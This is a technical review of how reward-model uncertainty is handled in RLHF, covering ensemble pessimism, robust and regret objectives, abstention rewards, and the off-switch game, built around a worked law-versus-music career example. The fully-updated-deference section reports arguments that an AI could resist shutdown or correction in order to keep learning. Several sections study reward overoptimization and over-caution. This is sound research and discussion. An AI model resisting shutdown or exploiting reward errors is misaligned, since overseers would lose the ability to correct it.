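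Coste and colleagues note that the mean is not a cautious rule, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average enough for the policy to exploit. The minimum guards against this unless every model overrates the answer. It has no setting to tune, but it ignores every score except the lowest, which can reduce performance. The variance penalty uses all the scores but requires choosing $\lambda$.

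### Deriving the penalty from an adversary

Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty from a single principle. They start from a distribution $p(r)$ over the reward of an answer and look for the effective reward, the one number that should replace it in training. They imagine an adversary who may swap $p$ for a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays for the change in KL divergence:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) \,\big\}.$$

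To solve this, let $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C},$$

which is $p$ tilted towards low rewards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = -\beta\log\frac{Q^*(r)}{p(r)} - \beta\log C$. Putting this into the adversary's problem gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log C.$$

The divergence on the right is never negative and equals zero only when $Q = Q^*$. The adversary therefore does best with $Q^*$, and the effective reward is

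$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is large, any change costs the adversary too much, so $Q^*$ stays close to $p$ and the effective reward approaches the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, changes are almost free and $Q^*$ puts all its weight on the lowest reward, which gives the minimum. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}] = e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, and

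$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The three ensemble rules are therefore special cases of one formula, and choosing one means making an assumption about the shape of the uncertainty and the reach of the adversary.

For the unfamiliar answer, with scores of 3, 3, 3, 0 and −1, the exact and the normal formulas give:

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Formula for a normal distribution |
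|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −13.60 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the normal formula gives a value far below the lowest of the five models' scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this defect but still recommend the formula as a default for small ensembles, because so few scores are only enough to estimate the mean and variance.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues also use the same $\beta$ for the adversary's cost and the KL penalty on the policy, though they say that the two need not be equal. With a KL weight of 0.005, the tied formula sets $\lambda$ to 100, so a standard deviation of only 0.1 lowers an answer's score by a full point, which is fifty times music's lead over law. By contrast, Coste and colleagues got their best results for best-of-n selection with $\lambda = 0.5$. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned $\lambda$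 may have compensated for badly calibrated variances, and that calibration becomes essential once $\beta$ fixes the penalty.

A second derivation reaches the opposite conclusion about uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues suppose that an answer with reward $r$ counts as "optimal" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$, after shifting rewards so that the highest possible is zero. Averaging over the uncertain reward and applying Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, gives an effective reward of

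$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

or $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$ in the normal case. Uncertainty now raises the score. At $\beta = 1$ the unfamiliar answer gets 2.51, compared with 0.26 under the pessimistic formula.

The case for caution depends on an optimizer searching for errors and nobody checking its choices. A distribution over rewards isn't enough by itself to justify caution. When people can label new answers during training, Barla and colleagues suggest exploring the optimistic approach with ensembles, because people would then be asked about the answers from which there is most to learn.

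### The first tests on language models

Coste and colleagues tested the three ensemble rules in the set-up of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and 46,000 prompts. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the gold model's labels and used them to optimize a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the disagreement among human annotators.

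In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, an ensemble of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. Selecting answers by the ensemble's lowest score, or by its mean score minus a variance penalty, led to no overoptimization in either condition, but selecting by the mean alone did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

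They also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which did reduce performance. This is good evidence that pessimism protects against a reward model's mistakes, but weaker evidence about preference gaps, because the flipped labels imitate annotators' mistakes rather than the absence of a ranking.

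In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that a KL penalty is weakest on bad answers, where developers need it most. The penalty on a sampled answer depends on the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. If the new policy gives a bad answer a lower probability than the reference policy did, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. They therefore added a separate penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the reward ensemble's scores.

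Zhai and colleagues built their ensemble from five low-rank adapters on one language model. Such adapters tend to be too similar for their disagreement to be a useful measure of uncertainty, so they added a term to the training loss that encourages differences between the members' weight matrices. On a dataset of helpful conversations, an ensemble built on a 7-billion-parameter model ranked 72.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned reward model. In their summarization test, training on the ensemble's mean score still led to marked overoptimization, which disappeared when they penalized uncertainty.

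The penalized policy earned lower scores from the reward model it was trained on but higher ones from the gold model. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits unfamiliar outputs "whether these outputs are high-quality or low-quality", and they list excessive caution about good answers as a limitation of the method. A policy can therefore avoid unfounded rankings and still pass over answers that people would have preferred.

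### Pessimism about whole reward functions

Penalizing each answer separately means assuming the worst about all of them at once, even if no single reward function could make them all bad. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether readers like jokes. A joking answer has reward $w$ and a serious one $-w$, where $w$ could be anything from −1 to 1. Each answer has a worst case of −1, but the two rewards always sum to zero, so a policy that gives each answer half the time averages zero whatever $w$ is.

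Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore optimize against one worst-case reward function at a time. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

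where $\mathcal{C}$ is a confidence region around the trained reward model. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each answer separately. The second term subtracts the reward of some reference answers, which can be any acceptable replies, such as samples from the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues added it to limit excessive caution.

The subtraction also provides the best example of why pessimism helps. Suppose the reference policy recommends law and music equally often, and the confidence region allows music's lead over law to lie anywhere from −0.98 to 1.02, around the estimate of 0.02. Relative to the reference policy, raising the probability of recommending music by $q$ loses $0.98q$ in the worst case, and lowering it by $q$ loses $1.02q$. The best choice under this objective is therefore to leave the odds unchanged, whereas ordinary training at $\beta = 0.005$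 multiplied the odds in favour of music by about 55.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the worst case into the reward model itself. They describe training as a game in which the policy seeks a high reward and the reward model tries to deny it one:

$$\min_r \max_\pi \; \big(V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under reward function $r$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on human comparisons and $\gamma$ is its weight. In each round of the main experiments, the current reward model selects the highest-scoring of 64 answers to a prompt. An update then lowers that answer's score relative to a reference answer while keeping the loss on the comparisons small. If the comparisons firmly support the selected answer's lead over the reference, reducing the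 lead raises the loss, which limits the reduction. Without such support, the lead can shrink with little increase in the loss.

They trained models with 1 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, and a larger language model judged the results against summaries written by people.

| Reward model used for PPO | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | Final KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
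| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, but training against the pessimistic one did not. The best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the best ordinary one, so the experiment shows that pessimism can replace the KL penalty here but is weak evidence that it works better. The experiment also shows that a good policy can be far from the reference policy. A KL penalty excludes such policies whether or not the reward model has good evidence about them, which Xu and colleagues consider a form of excessive pessimism. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, their method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with the penalty.

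Barla and colleagues apply pessimism to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They divide the data into $L$ parts and train one policy on each. After a correction puts the $L$ policies' probabilities for an answer on a common scale, the final policy gives that answer a probability proportional to the lowest of them. An answer therefore becomes likely only if every policy supports it.

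The system samples from this combination by having one policy propose an answer, which it accepts with a probability that depends on the least favourable of the $L$ policies. When the policies share no likely answer, the system rejects proposal after proposal. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could reply "I do not know" after a fixed number of failures, which would turn pessimism into abstention, but they leave this to future work.

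Ordinary direct preference optimization improved for a few passes over the data and then declined. The pessimistic version, using two or three ensemble members and a faster form that combines their policies token by token, improved and then levelled off. A Llama model trained this way won 76.1% of comparisons against its starting point, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization. Adding members did not always help, because each then had less data to learn from.

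### The cost of over-caution

Avoiding unfamiliar answers can work well when the reward model is poor. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers to school mathematics problems. A large prediction error on a new answer means the answer is probably atypical, so they subtracted the error from the answer's score. With best-of-512 selection, accuracy on such problems was 81.1%, compared with 71.5% for the unmodified reward model.

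On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks unlike the mathematics problems, the reward model alone reached only 1.7% with 512 answers. Subtracting the penalty raised this to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error gave 22.1%. Typicality was a better guide than the scores, but it doesn't measure quality, so this rule suits tasks on which the typical answer tends to be right. With a choice between careers, it would select the more common recommendation.

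Yu and colleagues criticize earlier methods for keeping the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original policy, which discourages improvements as much as any other change. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of KL penalties on individual tokens. They instead penalize an answer's distance from the reference policy's answers in a compressed internal space, which they train to retain only information relevant to people's preferences. They prove that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that space. The policy can then change its wording freely, but a novel answer may still look like an outlier.

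Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace over-caution to the standard by which robust methods judge a policy. Standard robust optimization maximizes the reward in the worst case. They minimize the worst-case regret, the difference between what the policy earns and what the best policy would have earned under the same reward function:

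$$\min_\pi \max_{r\in\mathcal{U}} \Big[\max_{\pi'} V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi)\Big].$$

The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the reward functions whose scores differ from the estimates by at most a total of $\delta$ on each prompt. Suppose two answers have estimated scores of 0.5 and 0, and $\delta = 1$. Maximizing the worst-case reward then means giving each answer half the time, despite the first answer's higher estimate. If the first answer's true score is 1.5, this policy's expected reward is 0.75 below the best possible, a regret of 0.75. Always giving the first answer has a maximum regret of 0.5, which occurs if the second answer's true score is 1. Giving the first answer 75% of the time minimizes the maximum regret, at 0.375.

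With music's lead of 0.02 and the same budget, the regret rule recommends music 51% of the time. So it barely acts on a lead much smaller than the uncertainty, but still makes use of a larger one. However, as the budget grows, both rules move toward treating all answers alike, which is a problem because most possible answers to a prompt are useless. Zhang and colleagues' objective moves toward the reference answers instead, which is safer.

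In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters trained against a reward model that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The regret method reached a peak improvement of 1.43 in gold score. GRPO and PPO, which used no pessimism, reached 1.27 and 1.20. Two established forms of pessimism did worse, as an ensemble with a variance penalty reached 1.00 and standard robust optimization reached 0.79. The comparison favours less cautious methods because it scores each method at its peak, before any decline, and developers without a gold model would not know when to stop. Even so, the results show that caution can prevent real gains as well as false ones.

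### What the guarantees assume

Several of these methods have mathematical guarantees. Most of these guarantees bound how much better a rival policy could be than the trained one. They hold only if the true reward meets certain conditions.

| Work | Condition on the true reward | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Lies in the confidence region, with a chosen probability | An infinitely wide network |
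| Xu and colleagues | Belongs to the class of reward models considered | The comparisons cover the rival policy |
| Barla and colleagues | Produces the labels through the Bradley-Terry model | Finite lists of prompts and answers; the data cover the rival policy |
| Yu and colleagues | Is linear | Suitable target and predictor networks |
| Wang and colleagues | Lies in the uncertainty set | Policies stay near the starting policy |

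Coverage means that the data include, often enough, the kinds of answer the rival policy gives. This is a reasonable condition, since no method can be guaranteed to match a policy without evidence about its answers. Some of the other conditions are far from what is done in practice. For a problem with only 1,000 prompts and 100 possible answers to each, Barla and colleagues' theorem requires 67 ensemble members for 95% confidence, while their experiments did well with two or three.

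The requirement that the uncertainty set contain the true reward matters most for preference gaps. If the set leaves out the true reward, the worst case in the set may be better than the truth, and the guarantee fails. Developers can reduce that risk by enlarging the set, which makes the system more cautious. But a larger set doesn't help when someone has a preference gap between law and music, because no reward function can represent the gap.

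Wang and colleagues also prove that minimizing regret earns at least as much true reward as maximizing the worst case, if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. That condition has no clear meaning for a pair without a ranking. A defender of pessimism can set aside the guarantees and cite the careers example, where training left the odds between law and music unchanged. That result required only that the confidence region contain reward functions favouring each career, so neither ranking had to be true.

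## The case for asking a human or abstaining when the reward is uncertain

In the careers example, pessimism kept training from favouring music over law, but the policy still recommended one of the two to everyone who asked. It could instead ask which career the person prefers, or decline to recommend either. On this view, an uncertain system should leave the choice to someone who knows more, rather than rank the options or penalize them. If uncertainty already gives a system a reason to ask, the system might not need a separate representation of preference gaps to avoid acting on unfounded rankings.

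### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims only to maximize a person's utility but does not know the utility $U$ of an action it is considering. It can act at once, do nothing (which has a utility of zero), or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she would approve are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$.

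If the person allows the action exactly when it is good for them, the gain from deferring is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The gain from asking is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. Even a confident robot gains something: if the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5.

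Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves the same if its distribution over reward functions is replaced by the average. The agent's uncertainty therefore affects its behavior only when it can ask someone about the reward.

The same calculation applies to law and music. Suppose a reward model scores a career in music 0.02 above one in law, with a standard deviation of 1 on the difference, and the person knows which career they prefer. Asking then gains about 0.39 over recommending music. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it would gain less than 0.0001. If the standard deviation is 1 and a pay rise adds 0.2 to the legal career, law leads by 0.18 and asking still gains about 0.32. If the penalty for asking is 0.05, the system asks both before and after the pay rise, and would stop only once one career led by about 1.3. So the pair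 passes the sweetening test, but a large enough improvement makes the system recommend a career without asking, just as it can end a real preference gap.

### When the answer is unreliable

Deferring helps only if the person's choice carries information about $U$. Otherwise, it never beats the better of the other two actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

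The assistant should tolerate more error in Alice's answers when it is more uncertain about what the booking is worth to her. Neth supposes that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception. In the confident case, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, so the assistant does better booking without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. In the first case, where the booking is worth between −40 and 60, asking is worth $18 - 26\epsilon$ and remains best until $\epsilon$ reaches about 31%.

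This is a problem when people have preference gaps. Someone torn between law and music may answer arbitrarily if the system insists on a choice. The expected value of an arbitrary answer is the average of the two careers' expected values, so asking can't do better than picking the career with the higher one. The game therefore gives a robot a reason to question people only if they have a preference that it doesn't know.

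Neth also doubts that every sensible agent would want the information. The argument for asking resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer foreseeably worse off. But agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that lack precise probabilities, can rationally refuse free information. Developers who combine pessimism with deferral therefore can't assume that the system will still ask.

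Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but reduces the value it produces, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Deferral by a system that learns from comparisons

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simply assign the robot its beliefs. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon have it learn them from the person's comparisons, as a reward model does. The robot fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible utility functions, and then considers replacing the status quo with a new option. It can make the change, leave things as they are or defer. The person's judgments may include random noise, which matters most when the options are close in value. Their Proposition 1 covers four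 cases:

| The person's choices | The robot is certain of their utility | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Free of noise | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Noisy | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected utility is at least that of either alternative |

When people are fallible, uncertainty is necessary for deference but doesn't guarantee it. A corollary adds a penalty for each message. Under that penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes, and an uncertain robot defers only when the expected gain makes up for the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalize messages. In RLHF, annotators impose such a penalty whenever they mark down a reply for asking a question.

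They also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, a robot received 30 noisy preferences generated from a random utility function and chose among the three actions. One version kept only the most probable utility function, much as an ordinary neural network does. It never deferred, and could not have, because deferring to a noisy adviser has no expected benefit under a single estimate. Three other versions, which used different approximations to the full distribution, did defer and made broadly similar decisions. An ordinary reward model is also a single estimate, so a system that relies on one has no such reason to defer.

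### Fully updated deference

The main objection is that a system which defers in order to learn will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the original argument. In it, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and gives each a probability of one third. It starts to maximize the first, sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button, and concludes that the first must be wrong. It then gives the other two a probability of one half each.

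Suppose the AI's best compromise between the candidate reward functions would score 0.5 on whichever is correct, while humans left to pursue their own goals would score 0.7. Accepting shutdown then beats compromising. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is correct, and then maximize that one. If this would score 0.95, it beats accepting shutdown, so an AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their conclusion, noting that other sources of information might lead a robot to disable its switch, learn, and only then decide.

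Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help. Arbital argues that once the AI expects no more useful evidence, it will act on the average of the remaining functions,

$$U_\Delta = \sum_i P(i)\, U_i,$$

which is a single, fixed utility function. Suppose a career adviser has asked every question it can, and still gives 51% to a function that puts music ahead by 1 and 49% to one that puts law ahead by 1. On average, music leads by 0.02. The adviser is almost as uncertain as it could be, but it has nothing left to ask, so it recommends music.

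The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a short debate between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time critic of the approach. Russell replied that an AI which can still learn will be cautious and ask permission, and that it should even announce a plan to "keep observing" unless observing is sure to be harmless. He argued that an AI could become certain of something badly wrong only if its initial beliefs gave the truth a probability of zero. He added that if those beliefs excluded the true utility function but included one that gave people 99.9% of the achievable utility, people would probably still do far better than on their own.

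Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops asking once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write to settle on values far from human ones. Unless the rule were perfect, the AI would need correction but refuse it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct.

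Later papers suggest that the conditions for deference are hard to meet. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that an agent with wrong initial beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within Russell's framework. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the off-switch result also assumes an AI that already tries to maximize a human's utility, which is an unsolved problem. A policy trained with RLHF, for example, learns to produce outputs that score well, which may not be the same as trying to maximize a human's utility.

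For preference gaps, the objection matters even if the AI is harmless. Russell and Yudkowsky argue about whether the system will find the true utility function. A system that has found it can reasonably stop asking. But the system will also stop asking someone who has a real preference gap between law and music, even though that person has no true utility function to find.

### Abstention as an action with a price

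A system that cannot ask anyone can still abstain. Developers who train a model to do so must decide what abstaining earns. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from an existing scheme for teaching language models to say "I don't know", which pays +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, an attempt is worth

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

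on average. The best policy therefore abstains exactly when $p$ is below one half.

Abstention now has a definite place in a complete ranking, above every attempt with less than an even chance of success and below every attempt with more. At $p = 0.5$, attempting and abstaining are equal. Raising $p$ to 0.51 makes the attempt worth 0.02, which is better than abstaining, so the tie at 0.5 is indifference by the sweetening test. Changing the reward for abstaining only changes the value of $p$ at which the two are equal. Pan and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which the user chooses a risk level $t$ and abstaining earns $2t-1$, so the best policy abstains when $p$ is below $t$.

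Pan and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. In each training step the model responds to a question eight times, and the share of correct answers among the responses that didn't abstain estimates $p$. The reward for abstaining is then $1-2p$, the expected loss avoided minus the expected gain given up. This changes the strength of the incentive to abstain but not the threshold, although they present it as an improvement on a fixed threshold. Abstaining still has the higher expected reward exactly when $p$ is below one half, because that is when $1-2p$ exceeds $2p-1$. With $p = 0.25$, abstaining beats attempting by 1, compared with 0.5 if the reward for abstaining were zero.

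Using this variable reward for abstaining directly reduced accuracy by 0.76 percentage points, because GRPO compares each answer with its group, and a higher reward for abstaining shrinks the credit for correct answers. The final method makes the adjustment after that comparison. On a measure that penalizes both missed and needless abstentions, it beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. Such a narrow margin from a single training run is weak evidence that the variable reward is better.

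The test datasets include subjective questions, which are the closest to preference gaps. But all the training questions had reference answers, and $p$ has no clear meaning for a question with no correct answer, such as whether to choose law or music.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a correct answer by defining the reward for abstaining relative to the options. Its policies assign people to a treatment, such as a drug, or to no treatment. The reward for abstaining is the average outcome of the two options plus a fixed bonus $b$. If the outcomes differ by $\tau$, the better option beats the average by $|\tau|/2$, so abstaining gives a higher reward when $|\tau| < 2b$. With a bonus of 0.02, the best policy picks the better option when the expected outcomes are 0.60 and 0.50 but abstains when they are 0.53 and 0.50.

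When the outcomes are known, this is equivalent to the tolerance band with a width of $2b$, and it fails on the two careers and their better-paid versions for the same reason. The bonus rewards declining to choose between nearly equal options, but options can be hard to compare without being nearly equal.

In practice the outcomes are unknown, and the learning algorithm handles that uncertainty. It finds the policy that performs best on half the data, collects others that do nearly as well and lets each of them abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one. It then uses the other half to select the abstaining policy with the highest value, including the bonus. With $n$ people in the data, the bound on how far this policy can fall short of the best non-abstaining one shrinks roughly as $1/(bn)$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ without a bonus. A hundred times more data cuts the first bound by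 a factor of nearly a hundred and the second by about ten. The rate is faster partly because the bonus counts towards the policy's value. Counting it makes sense if handing a case to a doctor really is worth $b$ more than a coin toss.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a system that defers to a second AI model instead of a person. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,766 human comparisons to estimate the difference in reward between two answers directly, which removes the unknown constant in individual scores. A Gaussian-process layer estimates epistemic uncertainty from how far each pair of answers lies from the training data. When that uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict.

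| Test set | No pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs sent | Same number sent at random | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 91.6% (42.5% of pairs) | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 81.9% (44.1% of pairs) | 77.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, the system got most of the benefit of the judge with fewer than half the calls. The time savings were smaller because the uncertain pairs were harder and took the judge longer. RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore style and notice small errors in content, left more room for improvement.

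The uncertainty signal is good at finding pairs that the reward model gets wrong, but fixing them improved the trained policy only modestly. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, a policy trained without the judge won 28.1% of comparisons. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge during training raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar number at random gave 28.5%. On MT-Bench, another test, policies trained with uncertainty-based routing scored between 7.63 and 7.71, compared with 7.65 without the judge.

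Xu, Lu and colleagues deliberately use only epistemic uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to a judge, since a judge can't remove real disagreement among people. If annotators had labelled a pair many times, choosing arbitrarily, the reward model's epistemic uncertainty about it would be low, and the pair would not go to the judge. The system would then use whatever small difference in reward the model had learned.

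An unfamiliar pair does reach the judge, which can declare a tie. The system records a tie as a probability of one half, or a reward difference of zero. Suppose the system sends the judge three replies, which recommend ordinary law, law with the pay rise, and music. The judge prefers law with the pay rise to ordinary law and declares music tied with both. If the system records a clear preference as a probability of 99%, the reward difference is 4.6. The training method credits each reply with its average lead over the other two, which gives 2.3 to law with the pay rise, 0 to music and −2.3 to ordinary law. Training then favours law with the pay rise over music, although the judge had declined to rank that pair.

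## The case that incomparability needs its own representation

Pessimism and deferral both treat a missing ranking as missing information. If the system can't determine which of two careers is better, it chooses cautiously or asks. But a person may know exactly how much income and creative work each career offers and still rank neither above the other. The missing ranking is then a settled fact about the person's values, and modeling it as uncertainty about a hidden ranking misrepresents those values. On this view, developers need a way to record that two outputs are incomparable, separate from any measure of the reward model's uncertainty.

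### The argument from evidence

Uncertainty about a single reward shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and label the same pair $n$ times. If the two scores are close, the estimated difference between them has a standard deviation of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. A system that ranks a pair once the estimated difference exceeds two standard deviations then needs roughly $(4/\Delta)^2$ labels for a true difference of $\Delta$. That is 400 labels for a difference of 0.2 and 40,000 for a difference of 0.02. With enough labels, the system ranks every pair whose scores are not exactly equal.

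More data would not remove a conflict between two values. We could give each career one score for income and another for creative fulfilment, and rank one career above another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

| Career | Income | Fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Law ($L$) | 4 | 0 |
| Law with a pay rise ($L^+$) | 4.2 | 0 |
| Music ($M$) | 0 | 4 |
| Music with a pay rise ($M^+$) | 0.2 | 4 |

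$L^+$ ranks above $L$ and $M^+$ above $M$, but neither legal career ranks above or below either musical one. Neither a tolerance band nor intervals around single scores could produce this pattern, and a threshold on the uncertainty of the lead produced it only while data were scarce. Two scores produce it even when there is no uncertainty about any number. A large enough improvement would still end the gap. For example, a legal career with a fulfilment score of 4 would beat music.

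A system can learn a person's separate utility functions from their choices. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon simulate a person with two utility functions who may keep several options instead of picking one. The person picks an option with utilities of (9.47, 3.05) over one with (7.25, 1.79) because it is better on both functions, but keeps both options when offered (9.47, 3.05) and (9.1, 8.88). From 100 choices among 60 options, a Gaussian process recovered the two functions, except for differences in scale that don't affect the choices. More choices would narrow the uncertainty about each function, but the last two options would stay unranked because each function ranks a different one higher.

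Benavoli and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often confuse how a system learns with what it learns. A learner can hold ordinary, precise probabilities about a person whose preferences are incomplete. They also distinguish conflict from limited discernment, where someone can't tell two nearly equal options apart. A tolerance band describes that person well, but not the person above who kept two options with second utilities that differ by 5.83.

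### Ignorance, vagueness or conflict

The argument assumes that the conflict is real. Perhaps one career is better for this person, who hasn't yet worked out how to weigh creative work against income. The sweetening test can't rule this out, because someone unsure about a large difference will also remain torn after a small pay rise.

Some evidence supports this reply. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), an experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, some subjects had to choose and others could defer. Those who could defer chose more consistently, but the difference appeared to narrow during the experiment, partly because the forced choosers seemed to learn their own preferences by introspection, without new information. This is what we would expect if they had been ignorant of their own ranking. But transitive, incomplete preferences explained the choices of most deferring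 subjects better than rational choice did. These subjects departed from utility maximization mainly by hesitating, and much less by making contradictory choices.

Even if the reply is right, a reward model's uncertainty is the wrong substitute. It measures ignorance about which answers annotators will give, and collecting more labels removes that ignorance even if the annotators remain undecided. Developers would still need to record the annotators' own doubt, as "don't know" instead of "incomparable", and that label should disappear once the annotators work out an answer.

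On the view that the ranking is indeterminate, "better" is vague, and some acceptable ways of making it precise put law first while others put music first. There is then no fact about which career is better for an annotator to discover. A probability distribution over these ways would suggest that one of them is correct but still undiscovered. A set of complete rankings fits the view more closely, and has much the same structure as the two scores for income and fulfilment. Someone who holds this view may object to the word "incomparable", but has as much reason as a defender of incomparability to want a representation that still applies under full information.

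A more practical worry is that people decline to choose for many reasons. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) lists several from psychology and philosophy: the difference may be too small to notice, neither option may be good enough, or both may be so attractive that choosing is unpleasant. An annotator who refuses to rank two bad replies hasn't revealed any conflict between values. Annotators will press a button marked "incomparable" in these cases as well as when there is a real preference gap.

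### Telling indecision from indifference in people

Indifference and indecision look the same in a single choice. Gerasimou's *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* tried to separate them with an experiment in which subjects made 50 decisions and could select several alternatives from a menu. One treatment required a choice, while the other also let subjects avoid or delay choosing at a small expected cost. An undecided person might pay that cost, but an indifferent person has no reason to, because any of the tied alternatives will do.

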